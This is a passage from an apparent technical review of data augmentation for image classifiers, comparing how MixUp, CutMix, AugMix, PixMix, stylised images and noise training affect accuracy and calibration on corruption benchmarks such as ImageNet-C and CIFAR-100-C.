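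The trade-off returned when Yucel and colleagues increased the blur, so that more of the detail came from the unlabelled image. On ImageNet-C, the mCE improved from 67.3 to 65.8. The corruption error fell from 85 to 75 for frosted-glass blur and from 69 to 62 for defocus blur, but rose from 58 to 63 for fog and from 63 to 68 for contrast. Clean error also rose, from 23.7% to 25.5%. The stronger blur made the overall result worse on a second benchmark with ten other corruptions, and they suspect this is because different frequencies dominate there. Noise and blur make up seven of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions, so protection at high frequencies tends to weigh heavily in its average, and a different selection of corruptions could reverse the ranking of methods with similar scores.

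### Colour jitter, MixUp and CutMix in terms of frequency

None of these groups drew a heat map for colour jitter alone, but adding the same brightness to every pixel changes only the zero frequency (the image's average), and contrast changes act mostly on low frequencies, as explained above. Colour jitter should therefore help mainly against fog, contrast and brightness changes, and do little against noise. The closest test is the contrast training by Saikia and colleagues, and its results match this prediction for fog and brightness but not entirely for noise.

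MixUp blends two images in the same proportion at every frequency, because the Fourier transform of a weighted average is the weighted average of the transforms. With λ = 0.7, the blend contains 70% of one image and 30% of the other at each frequency. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and tracked an 18-layer ResNet's accuracy on each part during training. With MixUp, overall accuracy was about the same as without it, but the network picked up much more from the high-frequency part. Wang and colleagues think this explains MixUp's accuracy gains, since nothing in the method favours low frequencies.

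MixUp increased the use of fine detail in Wang and colleagues' experiment, yet it improved robustness in *Robustmix* (Ngnawé, Heek and colleagues, 2023), lowering ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 78.1 to 67.5. The two experiments used different data and networks, so they don't contradict each other outright. But using high frequencies and being easily disturbed by them may well be separate properties. Wang and colleagues measured how well a network classifies intact fine detail, whereas a heat map measures how many errors follow when a wave is added.

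Robustmix itself is a version of MixUp that treats the frequencies unequally. It splits both images at a random frequency and blends the low parts with one weight, λ_L, and the high parts with another, λ_H. The first image's share of the label is

c·λ_L + (1 − c)·λ_H

where c is the fraction of energy that natural images have below the split. With c = 0.9, λ_L = 0.8 and λ_H = 0.3, the share is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, so the fine detail hardly counts. Robustmix lowered the mCE further, to 61.2, with clean accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 78.2% for MixUp and 76.3% for the baseline. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced c with the position of the split, which gives fine detail a larger say in the label, the mCE was 67.7, almost exactly MixUp's. Blending the bands separately thus brought no gain until the labels also discounted fine detail. The Robustmix network also kept more of its accuracy than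 the MixUp network when a filter removed high frequencies from the test images.

There is less evidence on CutMix, and it is conflicting. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) states that CutMix, like MixUp, pushes networks towards high frequencies, but relies on earlier work for this. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found that CutMix helped most on low-frequency components, followed by MixUp and then RandAugment, and that the order was reversed on high-frequency components. It tested vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another instead of sliding filters across it, so the ranking may not hold for convolutional networks. *AugMix* (2019) includes a heat map for a convolutional network trained with Cutout, which resembles the baseline's, with error rates above 80% at high frequencies.

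### Whether frequency preferences predict robustness

Several of these methods are based on the assumption that a network relying more on low frequencies will be more robust in general. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. They measured each network's accuracy on images with only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of frequencies left, divided it by clean accuracy, and averaged the four ratios. They did the same for the highest frequencies and compared both averages with accuracy on ordinary, corrupted, artistic and adversarially altered images.

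Across all 48 networks, reliance on low frequencies went with better accuracy only on adversarially altered images. On corrupted images, it went with somewhat better accuracy among networks without adversarial training, though with wide scatter, and with worse accuracy among adversarially trained ones. Some ability to use high frequencies went with better results on everything except adversarial images, though the gains eventually levelled off. No network recognised more than 9% of images from high frequencies alone.

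These are correlations, and they don't refute the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged accuracy over many corruptions, so a network that gains accuracy under noise and loses the same amount in fog looks unchanged. Their results do count against treating low-frequency reliance as a goal in itself. A small experiment in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) also counts against it, since training an 18-layer ResNet to favour low-frequency responses raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6%.

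## Colour jitter, MixUp and CutMix tested on corrupted images

MixUp usually makes a network a few percentage points more accurate on corrupted images, whereas Cutout and CutMix have little effect and sometimes make it less accurate. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) made the broadest comparison in *PIXMIX*, where they tested all three against their own method. They trained a WideResNet-40-4 for 100 epochs on each CIFAR dataset and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs.

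| Training | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10-C, average error | CIFAR-100, clean error | CIFAR-100-C, average error | ImageNet, clean error | ImageNet-C, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.4% | 26.4% | 21.3% | 50.0% | 23.9% | 78.2 |
| Cutout | 3.6% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 51.5% | 22.6% | 76.9 |
| MixUp | 4.2% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 48.0% | 22.7% | 72.7 |
| CutMix | 4.0% | 26.5% | 20.3% | 51.5% | 22.9% | 77.8 |

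On CIFAR-100, Cutout and CutMix reduced errors on clean images but increased them on corrupted ones. Corruption added 28.7 percentage points to the baseline's error, 31.6 to Cutout's, 31.2 to CutMix's and 26.9 to MixUp's. On ImageNet, Cutout and CutMix lowered the mean corruption error slightly, but by no more than we would expect from their gains on clean images. These differences are small compared with the improvement from PixMix, a method designed for corruption, which had an average error of 30.5% on CIFAR-100-C.

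Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in this comparison, training the CIFAR networks with 0.0001 for MixUp and 0.0005 for everything else. Hu and colleagues used 0.0005 throughout and still found that MixUp helped. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 49.4% to 53.3%, and that of a small WideResNet from 44.5% to 48.7%. The WideResNet's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.0% to 75.2%, so its gain under corruption can't be a side effect of better classification in general. Hu and colleagues trained each network only once, but MixUp also improved accuracy by almost four points in both of their comparisons on CIFAR-10-C.

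The set-up may also have put Cutout and MixUp at a disadvantage. The Cutout square was 16 pixels wide on both CIFAR datasets, although DeVries and Taylor had found 8 pixels best for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the MixUp network started from weights learned in ordinary training. Ngnawé and colleagues found a drop in mCE about twice as large with MixUp, and differences in training probably explain part of the gap.

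CutMix's poor result on CIFAR-100-C also depends on which corruptions the benchmark contains. Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-100-C̄, a later benchmark with different distortions. The average error was 52.0% for the baseline, 50.2% with Cutout, 49.8% with MixUp and 49.6% with CutMix. CutMix went from joint last to first on the same dataset with the same kind of network. MixUp had a lower error than the baseline on both benchmarks.

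### Noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions

Hendrycks and colleagues also report the ResNet-50 errors on each ImageNet-C corruption, relative to AlexNet's. The next table averages these errors within each of the benchmark's four corruption families. It omits CutMix because the published CutMix row has exactly the same numbers as the baseline, probably through a copying error.

| Family | Baseline | Cutout | MixUp | AutoAugment |
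|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 79.3 | 77.3 | 71.3 | 72.7 |
| Blur | 82.5 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Weather | 72.3 | 71.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Digital | 79.3 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

MixUp helped against every family of corruption, but much less against blur than against the others. It lowered corruption error most under contrast changes (75 to 64), frost (78 to 68) and Gaussian noise (78 to 69). Under frosted-glass blur, the error was 90 with or without MixUp.

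MixUp's gains under contrast changes and frost are fairly easy to explain, because the network has seen similar images in training. In a blend with λ = 0.7, the main picture appears at 70% of its normal contrast, with a faint second picture on top. A contrast corruption also weakens the picture, and the frost corruption lays a pattern of ice over it. These gains fit the suggestion by Harris and colleagues that MixUp protects mainly against changes that resemble its own blends. The gain under noise fits it less well, since a second photograph looks nothing like random specks. But MixUp alters all spatial frequencies in the same proportion, which may be why it helped against both noise and fog, whereas training on noise had improved results on noise and worsened them on fog.

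Averages over a whole benchmark can hide differences like these. Hu and colleagues also found that in the CIFAR versions, accuracy at the same nominal severity can differ by more than 40 percentage points between corruption types. At the mildest severity, ordinary networks already reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which leaves almost no room for an augmentation to help, so the average over five severities understates differences between methods under harsh corruption. Hu and colleagues adjusted the corruption strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-18 averages 86% at the mildest level and 52% at the harshest, with similar accuracy for each corruption type within a level.

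### Missing regions

CutMix and Cutout do make networks more robust to missing parts of an image. Yun and colleagues tested this on ImageNet validation images with the ResNet-50 networks from their main comparison. In one test they blacked out a square in the centre of each image, and in the other they blacked out everything except that square. They varied the side of the square from 0 to 224 pixels, the full width of the image.

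Cutout and CutMix clearly reduced errors in both tests, while MixUp reduced them only marginally. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, although its training images contain no blanked-out regions. The benefit apparently comes from training the network to recognise an object from part of it, regardless of what covers the rest.

Yun and colleagues also tested the networks on 50,000 images, each a mixture of two validation images, and counted how often a network predicted neither class. MixUp and CutMix both reduced these errors, while Cutout had almost no effect. The CutMix network made fewer errors even on MixUp blends, which it had not trained on.

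Yun and colleagues state in the abstract of the CutMix paper that the method improves robustness to input corruptions. Their main experiments on this used occluded images, mixed images and adversarial changes, but not noise, blur or weather. The results on CIFAR-100-C therefore don't contradict their measurements, but they are evidence against extending the claim to corruptions in general.

ImageNet-C̄, the ImageNet version of the later benchmark, includes both missing regions and noise among its ten corruptions, so the two can be compared directly. One corruption blanks out squares in a checkerboard pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error under this corruption of 55% for the baseline, 49% with either Cutout or MixUp, and 47% with CutMix. This was CutMix's largest gain on the benchmark. Under blue noise, which is fine-grained, the error was 62% for the baseline, 64% with either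 Cutout or CutMix, and 58% with MixUp. MixUp improved on the baseline under all ten corruptions.

Missing pixels and noisy pixels affect a convolutional network very differently. When a black square hides a cat's face, the filters over its tail and hind legs receive the same numbers as before. The averaging before the final layer still passes on their responses, so the network can recognise the cat if it has learned to use tails and legs as well as faces. Cutout and CutMix train the network to use more parts of an object in this way. Noise changes the numbers under every filter, so learning to use more parts helps less, and CutMix does not train the network on damaged texture.

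If this explanation is right, putting noise inside the square should help. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (Lewy and Mańdziuk, 2021) describes Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise only within a Cutout-style square. Its inventors had observed that Cutout can raise clean accuracy without ensuring robustness, while noise over the whole image raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Patch Gaussian had a lower error on corrupted images than Cutout followed by noise, and than either technique applied alone to half of the training batches. It also kept clean accuracy high.

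### Colour jitter

None of these comparisons tests colour jitter alone, so we have to infer its effect from experiments that combine it with other operations. This is a serious gap because colour jitter's overlap with some of the test corruptions should make its effect the easiest to predict.

Fadhilah, Warsito and Faridah (2026), in *Enhanced Robustness in Image Classification through DistortionMix*, come close to a test of contrast jitter. Their program changes each pixel value x of an image with average value m to

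x′ = m + a·(x − m)

where a is a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. With a = 0.5, a pixel of 0.8 in an image that averages 0.4 becomes 0.6, halfway to the average. The program does this to about 10% of the training images, adds mild Gaussian noise to another 10%, turns 1% of the pixels black or white in a further 10%, and leaves the rest alone.

Fadhilah and colleagues fine-tuned more than fifteen network designs on CIFAR-10 with and without this mixture. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose by one or two percentage points for most designs and by 13.8 for the one that gained most. The gain is modest for a method that trains on mild forms of three of the test corruptions. The average combines the effects of contrast changes and two kinds of noise, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the contrast changes contributed anything.

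AutoAugment gives some indirect evidence about colour jitter, since its operations normally include changes to brightness, contrast and colour. In the ResNet-50 results by Hendrycks and colleagues, it lowered the corruption error for brightness from 62 to 55, while MixUp lowered it to 59. AutoAugment also lowered the error for contrast from 75 to 68 and for fog from 69 to 64, but MixUp lowered these further, to 64 and 62. AutoAugment reduced the error under Gaussian noise by seven points too, which colour changes are unlikely to have caused. Its rotations, shears and other operations probably account for a good part of all these gains.

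The clearest evidence on colour jitter comes from Saikia and colleagues, whose contrast training helped against fog but not blur. Colour jitter probably has similar effects on its own, but their network had already been trained with AugMix, so the size of the effect without AugMix is unknown.

### Variants of CutMix

CutMix chooses its rectangle at random, so it may paste a patch of grass over a dog's head and label the result as partly grass-picture, partly dog. Several methods try to avoid such mismatches. Some use saliency, an estimate of which parts of a picture carry the most information about its content:

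- SaliencyMix cuts out the most salient rectangle of one image and pastes it into the other.
- PuzzleMix rearranges patches so that the salient parts of both images stay visible.
- ResizeMix shrinks the whole second image and pastes it in, so no part of it is lost.
- FMix keeps the random choice but cuts along irregular outlines instead of a rectangle.
- AutoMix and AdAutoMix train an additional network to produce the mixtures.

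*SUMix* (Qin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) and *S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) list accuracies for such methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C.

| Method | Qin and colleagues: clean | Qin and colleagues: corrupted | Islam and colleagues: clean | Islam and colleagues: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 78.17% | 43.06% | 79.45% | 46.66% |
| SaliencyMix | 79.12% | 43.73% | – | – |
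| ResizeMix | 80.01% | 46.12% | – | – |
| FMix | 79.69% | 48.79% | 78.91% | 50.58% |
| PuzzleMix | – | – | 79.96% | 51.04% |
| AutoMix | – | – | 80.02% | 50.75% |
| AdAutoMix | – | – | 81.55% | 51.44% |

CutMix comes last in both lists, four to six points behind FMix. Better classification in general probably doesn't explain the gap, because FMix has lower clean accuracy than CutMix in the figures from Islam and colleagues. Saliency doesn't seem to be the deciding factor either. SaliencyMix scores less than a point above CutMix under corruption, and FMix comes within half a point of PuzzleMix even though it doesn't use saliency. The shape of the pasted region may matter more, but this is only a guess because the methods also differ in how they draw λ.

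Neither list includes a network trained without mixing or one trained with MixUp, so the lists can't show whether any of these methods improves on ordinary training. The closest available baseline is the similar 18-layer network that Hu and colleagues trained without mixing, which classified 49.4% of CIFAR-100-C images correctly. Both CutMix figures are below that, consistent with the PixMix comparison, where CutMix also did worse than ordinary training. The best variants are only one or two points above the baseline. The comparison with Hu and colleagues' network is rough because the three groups used different training settings, and Qin and colleagues averaged over nineteen corruptions instead of the standard fifteen.

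Both groups were also promoting their own method. Islam and colleagues report 53.84% for S²-FracMix, which mixes salient patches and fractals into the same image and also applies MixUp, CutMix and ResizeMix at random. Their figures for the rival methods are probably not from new experiments. In their main CIFAR-100 comparison, which they took from the AdAutoMix paper, a ResNet-18 trained with PuzzleMix has a clean accuracy of 81.13%, but the corruption table lists its clean accuracy as 79.96%. Their own method has 82.74% in both. If the rivals' corruption scores also come from an earlier publication, the lead of S²-FracMix may partly reflect different training.

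Copied baselines can also look like independent confirmation. Qin and colleagues, *S²-FracMix* (in its main comparison) and *InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) all report a clean accuracy of 78.17% for ResNet-18 with CutMix. Agreement to the second decimal place is much more likely to come from reuse than from three separate training runs.

The SUMix method itself provides a useful test of whether mismatched labels are what makes CutMix weak under corruption. It leaves the mixed picture alone and corrects the label, replacing the first image's share λ with

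λ′ = λ·exp(−d₁) / [λ·exp(−d₁) + (1 − λ)·exp(−d₂)]

where d₁ and d₂ measure how far the network's response to the mixture is from its responses to the two original images. Suppose each image fills half of the mixture, but the pasted part hides the first image's object, so that d₁ is 0.8 and d₂ is 0.2. The first image's share of the label then falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. SUMix also adds a term to the loss that takes account of how uncertain the network is about each mixture.

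With these changes, CutMix's accuracy rose by 1.61 points on clean images and by 1.25 points on CIFAR-100-C. FMix, SaliencyMix and ResizeMix also gained less on corrupted images than on clean ones. Qin and colleagues also covered increasing portions of ImageNet images with blank patches, and the corrected labels improved accuracy on these images for all four methods. Better labels make these methods somewhat more accurate, but they don't narrow the accuracy gap between clean and corrupted images.

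### Accuracy under corruption and calibration

Stronger mixing can raise accuracy on corrupted images while making a network's confidence estimates less reliable. Hu and colleagues examined this with MixUp and two related methods. Manifold Mixup blends the network's internal responses instead of the pixels, and NoisyMix adds noise to this blending and penalises unstable predictions. The table gives their results for MixUp with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 as α increases, which makes nearly equal blends more common. They ran the baseline separately from the other four networks.

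| MixUp strength | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, clean images | ECE, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MixUp | 75.45% | 3.34% | 17.56% |
| α = 0.2 | 76.97% | 2.52% | 10.14% |
| α = 0.4 | 78.45% | 11.38% | 10.89% |
| α = 0.6 | 78.66% | 11.32% | 10.44% |
| α = 1.0 | 79.16% | 14.70% | 12.57% |

Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness and calibration, but plain MixUp worsened calibration mainly on clean images. On corrupted images, every MixUp network was better calibrated than the baseline, probably because an ordinary network's confidence stays high when corruption makes it wrong, so any method that lowers confidence brings it closer to the network's accuracy. On clean images, the same reduction makes confidence too low. The network with α = 1 classified 95.7% of them correctly but had an ECE of 14.7%. If its confidence was too low throughout, its average confidence was only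 about 81%.

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same pattern with a related measure that squares the gaps before averaging them. On CIFAR-10, MixUp raised this calibration error from 6.4% to 12.5% on clean images and lowered it from 22.7% to 12.1% on corrupted ones. Lower confidence did not help on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, where the error rose from 19.7% for the baseline to 44.6% with MixUp and 43.5% with CutMix.

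With NoisyMix, strong mixing damaged calibration on corrupted images too, and improved accuracy little. As α rose from 0.2 to 1.0, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C stayed at about 91.5%, while ECE rose from 4.2% to 21.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 71.3% and ECE from 4.1% to 21.7%. These are single runs, and accuracy didn't rise steadily with α in every series. Still, a user who cares about calibration could apparently avoid most of the damage by choosing a small α, and would lose at most about two points of accuracy.

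Hu and colleagues' own remedy, DRO-Augment, keeps the strong mixing and changes the loss. It is based on distributionally robust optimisation, in which the network minimises its average loss on the worst dataset within a certain distance of the real one. The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the images, on average, to turn one dataset into the other. Searching through all such datasets is impractical. But if the allowed distance ρ is small, the most harmful way to move an image is in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and this adds roughly ρ times the length of the loss gradient. The program therefore minimises

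average loss + ρ · [(1/n) Σ_i ‖∇ℓ(x_i)‖^q]^(1/q)

where the x_i are the n mixed training images, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and q depends on how one measures distance. This is the gradient penalty that had little effect on accuracy in the tests of MixUp theory.

The penalty's effect on calibration was much larger. With MixUp at α = 1 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the ECE from 12.4% to 7.3% on corrupted images and from 14.0% to 7.5% on clean ones, which was still well above the baseline's 3.3% on clean images. With NoisyMix, the ECE fell from 20.8% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 21.9% to 13.0% on CIFAR-100-C, where accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 71.5%. The penalty also slows training because it requires computing an additional gradient.

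The penalty is less useful when the mixing is weak. With MixUp at α = 0.2, the penalty lowered the ECE on clean images from 2.5% to 1.1% for CIFAR-10 and from 3.5% to 1.4% for CIFAR-100. On corrupted images, it raised the ECE from 10.1% to 11.0% for CIFAR-10 and from 8.5% to 10.7% for CIFAR-100. A network trained with weak mixing is probably still overconfident on corrupted images, so a penalty that restores confidence makes its calibration worse.

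## Augmentations designed for corrupted images

Researchers have designed several augmentation methods specifically for corrupted images. One of them, PixMix, lowered the average error on CIFAR-100-C from 50.0% to 30.5%. Most of these methods keep the original label and show the network far more varied versions of each picture than crops and flips provide. Their gains on the standard benchmarks are large, but it is harder to tell whether they protect against distortions in general or mainly against those that resemble their own operations.

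### AugMix

A long chain of random operations produces varied images, but after a rotation, a shear and two colour changes the object may be unrecognisable. AugMix avoids this by averaging the results of several short chains and mixing the original back in. *AugMix* gives the procedure:

1. Apply between one and three random operations to the image, one after another. Do this three times, each time starting from the original, to get three altered copies c₁, c₂ and c₃.
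2. Draw three random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and average the copies with these weights.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and compute x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃).
4. Repeat all of this with fresh random choices to get a second version.

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment's list, including rotations, shifts, shears, posterising (which reduces the number of brightness levels) and solarising. It leaves out the contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations and uses no noise or blur, so that none of its operations is the same as a test corruption.

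The network then processes the original and both mixed versions, which gives three lists of class probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. The loss is

loss = cross-entropy(p₀, y) + λ·JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

where λ is a fixed weight, unrelated to the λ of MixUp. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three lists are from their average M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)/3:

JS = ⅓·(KL[p₀‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]), with KL[p‖M] = Σ_k p(k)·log(p(k)/M(k))

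Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both mixed versions, with "dog" as the only alternative. The average probability of "cat" is 0.7, and JS is about 0.054. If all three probabilities were equal, JS would be zero, whatever their value. The loss uses the label only for the original image, and the mixed versions only push the network towards giving the same probabilities on all three.

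With a small WideResNet, AugMix lowered the average error from 26.9% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 53.3% to 35.9% on CIFAR-100-C. Training on single random chains of operations, without blending or the consistency loss, lowered the CIFAR-10-C error to 17.0%, so well over half of the gain came from more varied operations. Blending the chains lowered the error to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%. Adding MixUp to AugMix raised it to 13.3%.

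AugMix also improved calibration on both clean and corrupted images, while MixUp improved it only on corrupted ones. Averaged over four networks, AugMix reduced the squared-gap calibration error from 5.7% to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10-C. With MixUp, the error was 13.9% on CIFAR-10 and 11.4% on CIFAR-10-C.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The two largest improvements were under contrast changes (79 to 58) and motion blur (84 to 66). AugMix includes neither operation but can produce similar effects. One of its operations stretches an image's contrast to the full range, and a blend of shifted copies looks much like motion blur.

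### Mixing in other pictures: PixMix and DeepAugment

AugMix varies only the training image itself, whereas PixMix mixes in pictures from outside the dataset. For PixMix, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular filters in a network. They argue that a network benefits from complex structure in its training images, and that random noise adds only disorder.

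Half of the time, the program first applies one ordinary operation to the training photograph. It then mixes the image in up to four rounds. In each round, it takes either an altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the collection, and adds it to the current image or multiplies the two, with random weights. The result keeps the photograph's label.

About four fifths of the gain on CIFAR-100-C needed neither fractals nor feature visualisations. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced these with ordinary photographs from the internet, the error was 34.5%. But mixing only altered copies of the same photograph, with no outside pictures, made the results much worse.

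PixMix's lead over AugMix is also smaller than it looks. AugMix had an error of 35.4% in this comparison, but Hendrycks and colleagues trained it without the consistency loss, which had lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C by about four points in the original AugMix experiments. The complete method might have come within a point or two of PixMix. On ImageNet-C, PixMix lowered the mCE by 12.4 points, from 78.2 to 65.8, and the complete AugMix had lowered it by 12.2 points from a different baseline. However, PixMix takes less computation because it applies about two operations per image instead of up to nine and doesn't need three versions of each image in every batch.

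DeepAugment passes each photograph through a second network that outputs another image, and distorts that network's internal representation on the way. This alters the pictures in ways that no list of simple operations would. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured an average error on ImageNet-C of 58.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 46.6% with DeepAugment, and 41.0% with DeepAugment and AugMix together. DeepAugment seems to add little on small images. In tests by Siedel and colleagues, adding it to AugMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 63.0% to 63.4% and lowered clean accuracy by two points.

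### Stylised images and the shape-bias dispute

Geirhos and colleagues (2019) repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a cat keeps its outline, but its fur may be replaced by the brushwork of a seascape. Texture is then almost useless for predicting the class, so the network has to rely on shape.

A widely used version of style transfer, adaptive instance normalisation, works on the response maps of a pretrained network. If c is a map computed from the photograph and s the same map computed from the painting, it replaces c with

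σ(s)·(c − μ(c))/σ(c) + μ(s)

where μ and σ are a map's mean and standard deviation. The new map has the layout of the photograph and the overall statistics of the painting, and a second network turns the maps back into an image.

Training ResNet-50 on photographs and stylised images together raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 45.2%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 74.6%. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gain in robustness to the network relying more on shape. But stylising also makes the training images much more varied, which could explain the gain equally well.

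Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations with edge drawings, which show the outlines of a photograph in white on black, without texture or variation in style. They trained 18-layer ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes, first on one kind of altered image and then on altered images and photographs together. All the networks classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly. The researchers then tested each network on 100 pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

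| Altered training images | Named by shape | Named by texture | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge drawings relied on shape more than the one trained on stylised photographs, but it was less accurate on corrupted images than a network trained on photographs alone. The most robust network had a fairly weak preference for shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that shape bias is a by-product. Taking the styles from other training photographs worked almost as well as taking them from paintings.

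Unequal training weights complicate the comparison between edge drawings and stylised photographs. In the second stage, stylised photographs had full weight in the loss, but edge drawings had only a hundredth of the weight of photographs because a larger weight reduced clean accuracy. The plain edge drawings may therefore have done little for robustness partly because the network barely trained on them in that stage. The comparison between plain and stylised edge drawings avoids this problem, because both had the same small weight and the same outlines. Adding styles to the edge drawings raised accuracy under corruption by almost ten points.

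A further experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that ordinary networks already contain robust features but make little use of them. They froze all the filters of a network trained only on photographs and retrained just the numbers that rescale and shift each response map, using images with one of the test corruptions. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% under Gaussian blur and from 66.6% to 81.0% under frost. The experiment is useful for studying the network, but these accuracies are not a fair benchmark result because the retraining used the test corruption. If the finding holds more widely, augmentation may work partly by changing how much weight a network gives to features it would have learned anyway.

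### Noise training and NoisyMix

Yin and colleagues had found that training on Gaussian noise lowers accuracy in fog and at low contrast, and several other groups that it helps little beyond noise itself. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, obtained much better results by tuning the noise. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50, added noise to only half of the images in each batch, and tried many noise strengths. The best setting was very strong noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing the strength at random from several smaller values protected less well against the other corruptions.

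Leaving half of the images clean is probably important to the method. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) also found that ordinary noise training made a network perform worse under weather and digital corruptions, and recommends adding noise to half of each batch as a simple fix.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise generated by a small second network. This generator learns to confuse the classifier as much as possible with noise of a fixed overall strength, while the classifier learns to resist it. The basic version generates noise for each pixel separately. A variant correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels, which produces small blotches that resemble snow.

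NoisyMix combines most of the ideas above. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, start from Noisy Feature Mixup, which blends two images, or a network's internal responses to them, and then adds noise to the blend:

(1 + σ₁ξ₁) ⊙ (λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂) + σ₂ξ₂

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are random noise, and σ₁ and σ₂ set their strength. NoisyMix also trains on AugMix versions of the images. Its consistency loss compares the network's output on a blend of two ordinary images with its output on the same blend of their AugMix versions.

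The gains from these parts are nearly additive. On CIFAR-100-C, a small WideResNet reached 47.4% accuracy with ordinary training, 58.7% with Noisy Feature Mixup, 64.0% with AugMix images alone and 71.9% with everything combined.

ImageNet-C includes three noise corruptions, so methods that train on noise have an advantage on it. Both papers therefore also report accuracy on the other twelve corruptions. The next table combines their ResNet-50 results.

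| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 12 corruptions without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% |
| Stylised images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| MixUp | 77.5% | 46.2% | 48.4% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise, tuned | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise with blotches, stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |
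| NoisyMix | 77.6% | 52.3% | 52.4% |

Averaged over all fifteen corruptions, tuned Gaussian noise ranks above AugMix. On the twelve without noise, it ranks below both AugMix and plain MixUp. The averages imply that noise training raised accuracy on the three noise corruptions from about 27% to 59%, roughly three fifths of its total gain. Accuracy on the other twelve rose by almost five points on average, which is much better than earlier researchers had found, though accuracy on fog could have fallen. NoisyMix's lead over AugMix shrinks from 4.0 points to about 2 when the noise corruptions are left out. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise only inside a square, barely improves accuracy on the twelve corruptions without noise.

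### Resemblance to the test corruptions

Leaving out the noise corruptions is an easy correction because Gaussian noise obviously resembles shot noise. The overlap between AugMix's shifted copies and motion blur is less obvious, and removing operations by name doesn't eliminate it. Rusak and colleagues also point to the similarity between posterising and JPEG compression. If overlaps like these explain the gains, a high score on ImageNet-C is little evidence of how well a classifier handles distortions outside the benchmark.

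Mintun and colleagues devised a measure of this resemblance. They describe a transformation t, which may be an augmentation or a corruption, by how far it moves images on average in the penultimate layer of an ordinarily trained network:

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

where h(x) is the layer's output. To compare an augmentation method with a corruption, they draw 100,000 random augmentations a from the method and find the one closest to the average of the corruption's samples c:

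distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average over c of f(c)‖

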